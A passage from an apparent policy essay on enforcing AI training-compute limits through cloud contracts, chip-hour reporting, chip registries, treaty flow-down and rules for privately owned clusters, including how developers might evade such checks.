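Even a statute might fail if it punished providers only for violations they knew about. Google's 24-hour correction procedure begins when Google "becomes aware" of a violation of its AUP, and AWS's customers must suspend an End User when they "become aware" of one. A company that doesn't look for violations may never have to act, and it keeps the customer's payments.

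Some providers also invest in their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, have both invested in Anthropic and rent computing to it. If either found that Anthropic had exceeded a limit, it could lose income from the cloud contract, and its investment could fall in value.

A duty to report fixed figures would leave less room for this kind of ignorance. The provider would send the verifier the chip-hours of every customer above the threshold, without deciding whether any of them looked suspicious. The verifier could then compare the reports with other evidence. If a provider had bought 100,000 chips but accounted for only 70,000, it would have to explain whether the rest were idle, rented to customers below the threshold or missing from its reports. Ansari thinks a registry of advanced chips is feasible in the near term. Electricity meters could also give a rough check on whether machines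 reported as idle were running.

### Other clouds and privately owned chips

A developer that dislikes the clauses can look for a provider without them. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their proposals would succeed only if many countries adopted them, since developers might otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Finding 30,000 connected chips at short notice is difficult, but a developer planning a run a year ahead would have time.

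Treaty members could use the supply of chips to extend the clauses to foreign clouds. A manufacturer would sell advanced chips only to operators that promised to put the clauses in their customers' contracts, so the flow-down would begin with the manufacturer. This would resemble the American rule of November 2026, and it would work only if operators couldn't buy comparable chips from a country outside the treaty. Operators would have far fewer alternatives if the agreement included both the United States and China.

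No cloud contract covers a developer that owns its machines. Heim and colleagues argue that AI companies shouldn't be able to escape oversight by describing their computing as internal use, so a law would have to treat the owner of a large cluster as if it were a provider. The revoked executive order of October 2023 partly did this by requiring companies to report clusters with sufficiently fast networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, so a cluster of 30,000 would have been too small to report.

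A developer can also hide part of a run by using its own machines alongside rented ones. Suppose the developer in the split-run example used its own chips in place of one of the three providers. The combined billing records would show 48 million chip-hours, enough for about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent of peak. The developer would still have to declare the run, because the total exceeds 28 million chip-hours. But it could leave out its own machines and claim to be well within the limit, and the billing records would support that claim. To disprove it, the verifier would need a register of privately owned chips or a legal right to inspect the developer's data centre.
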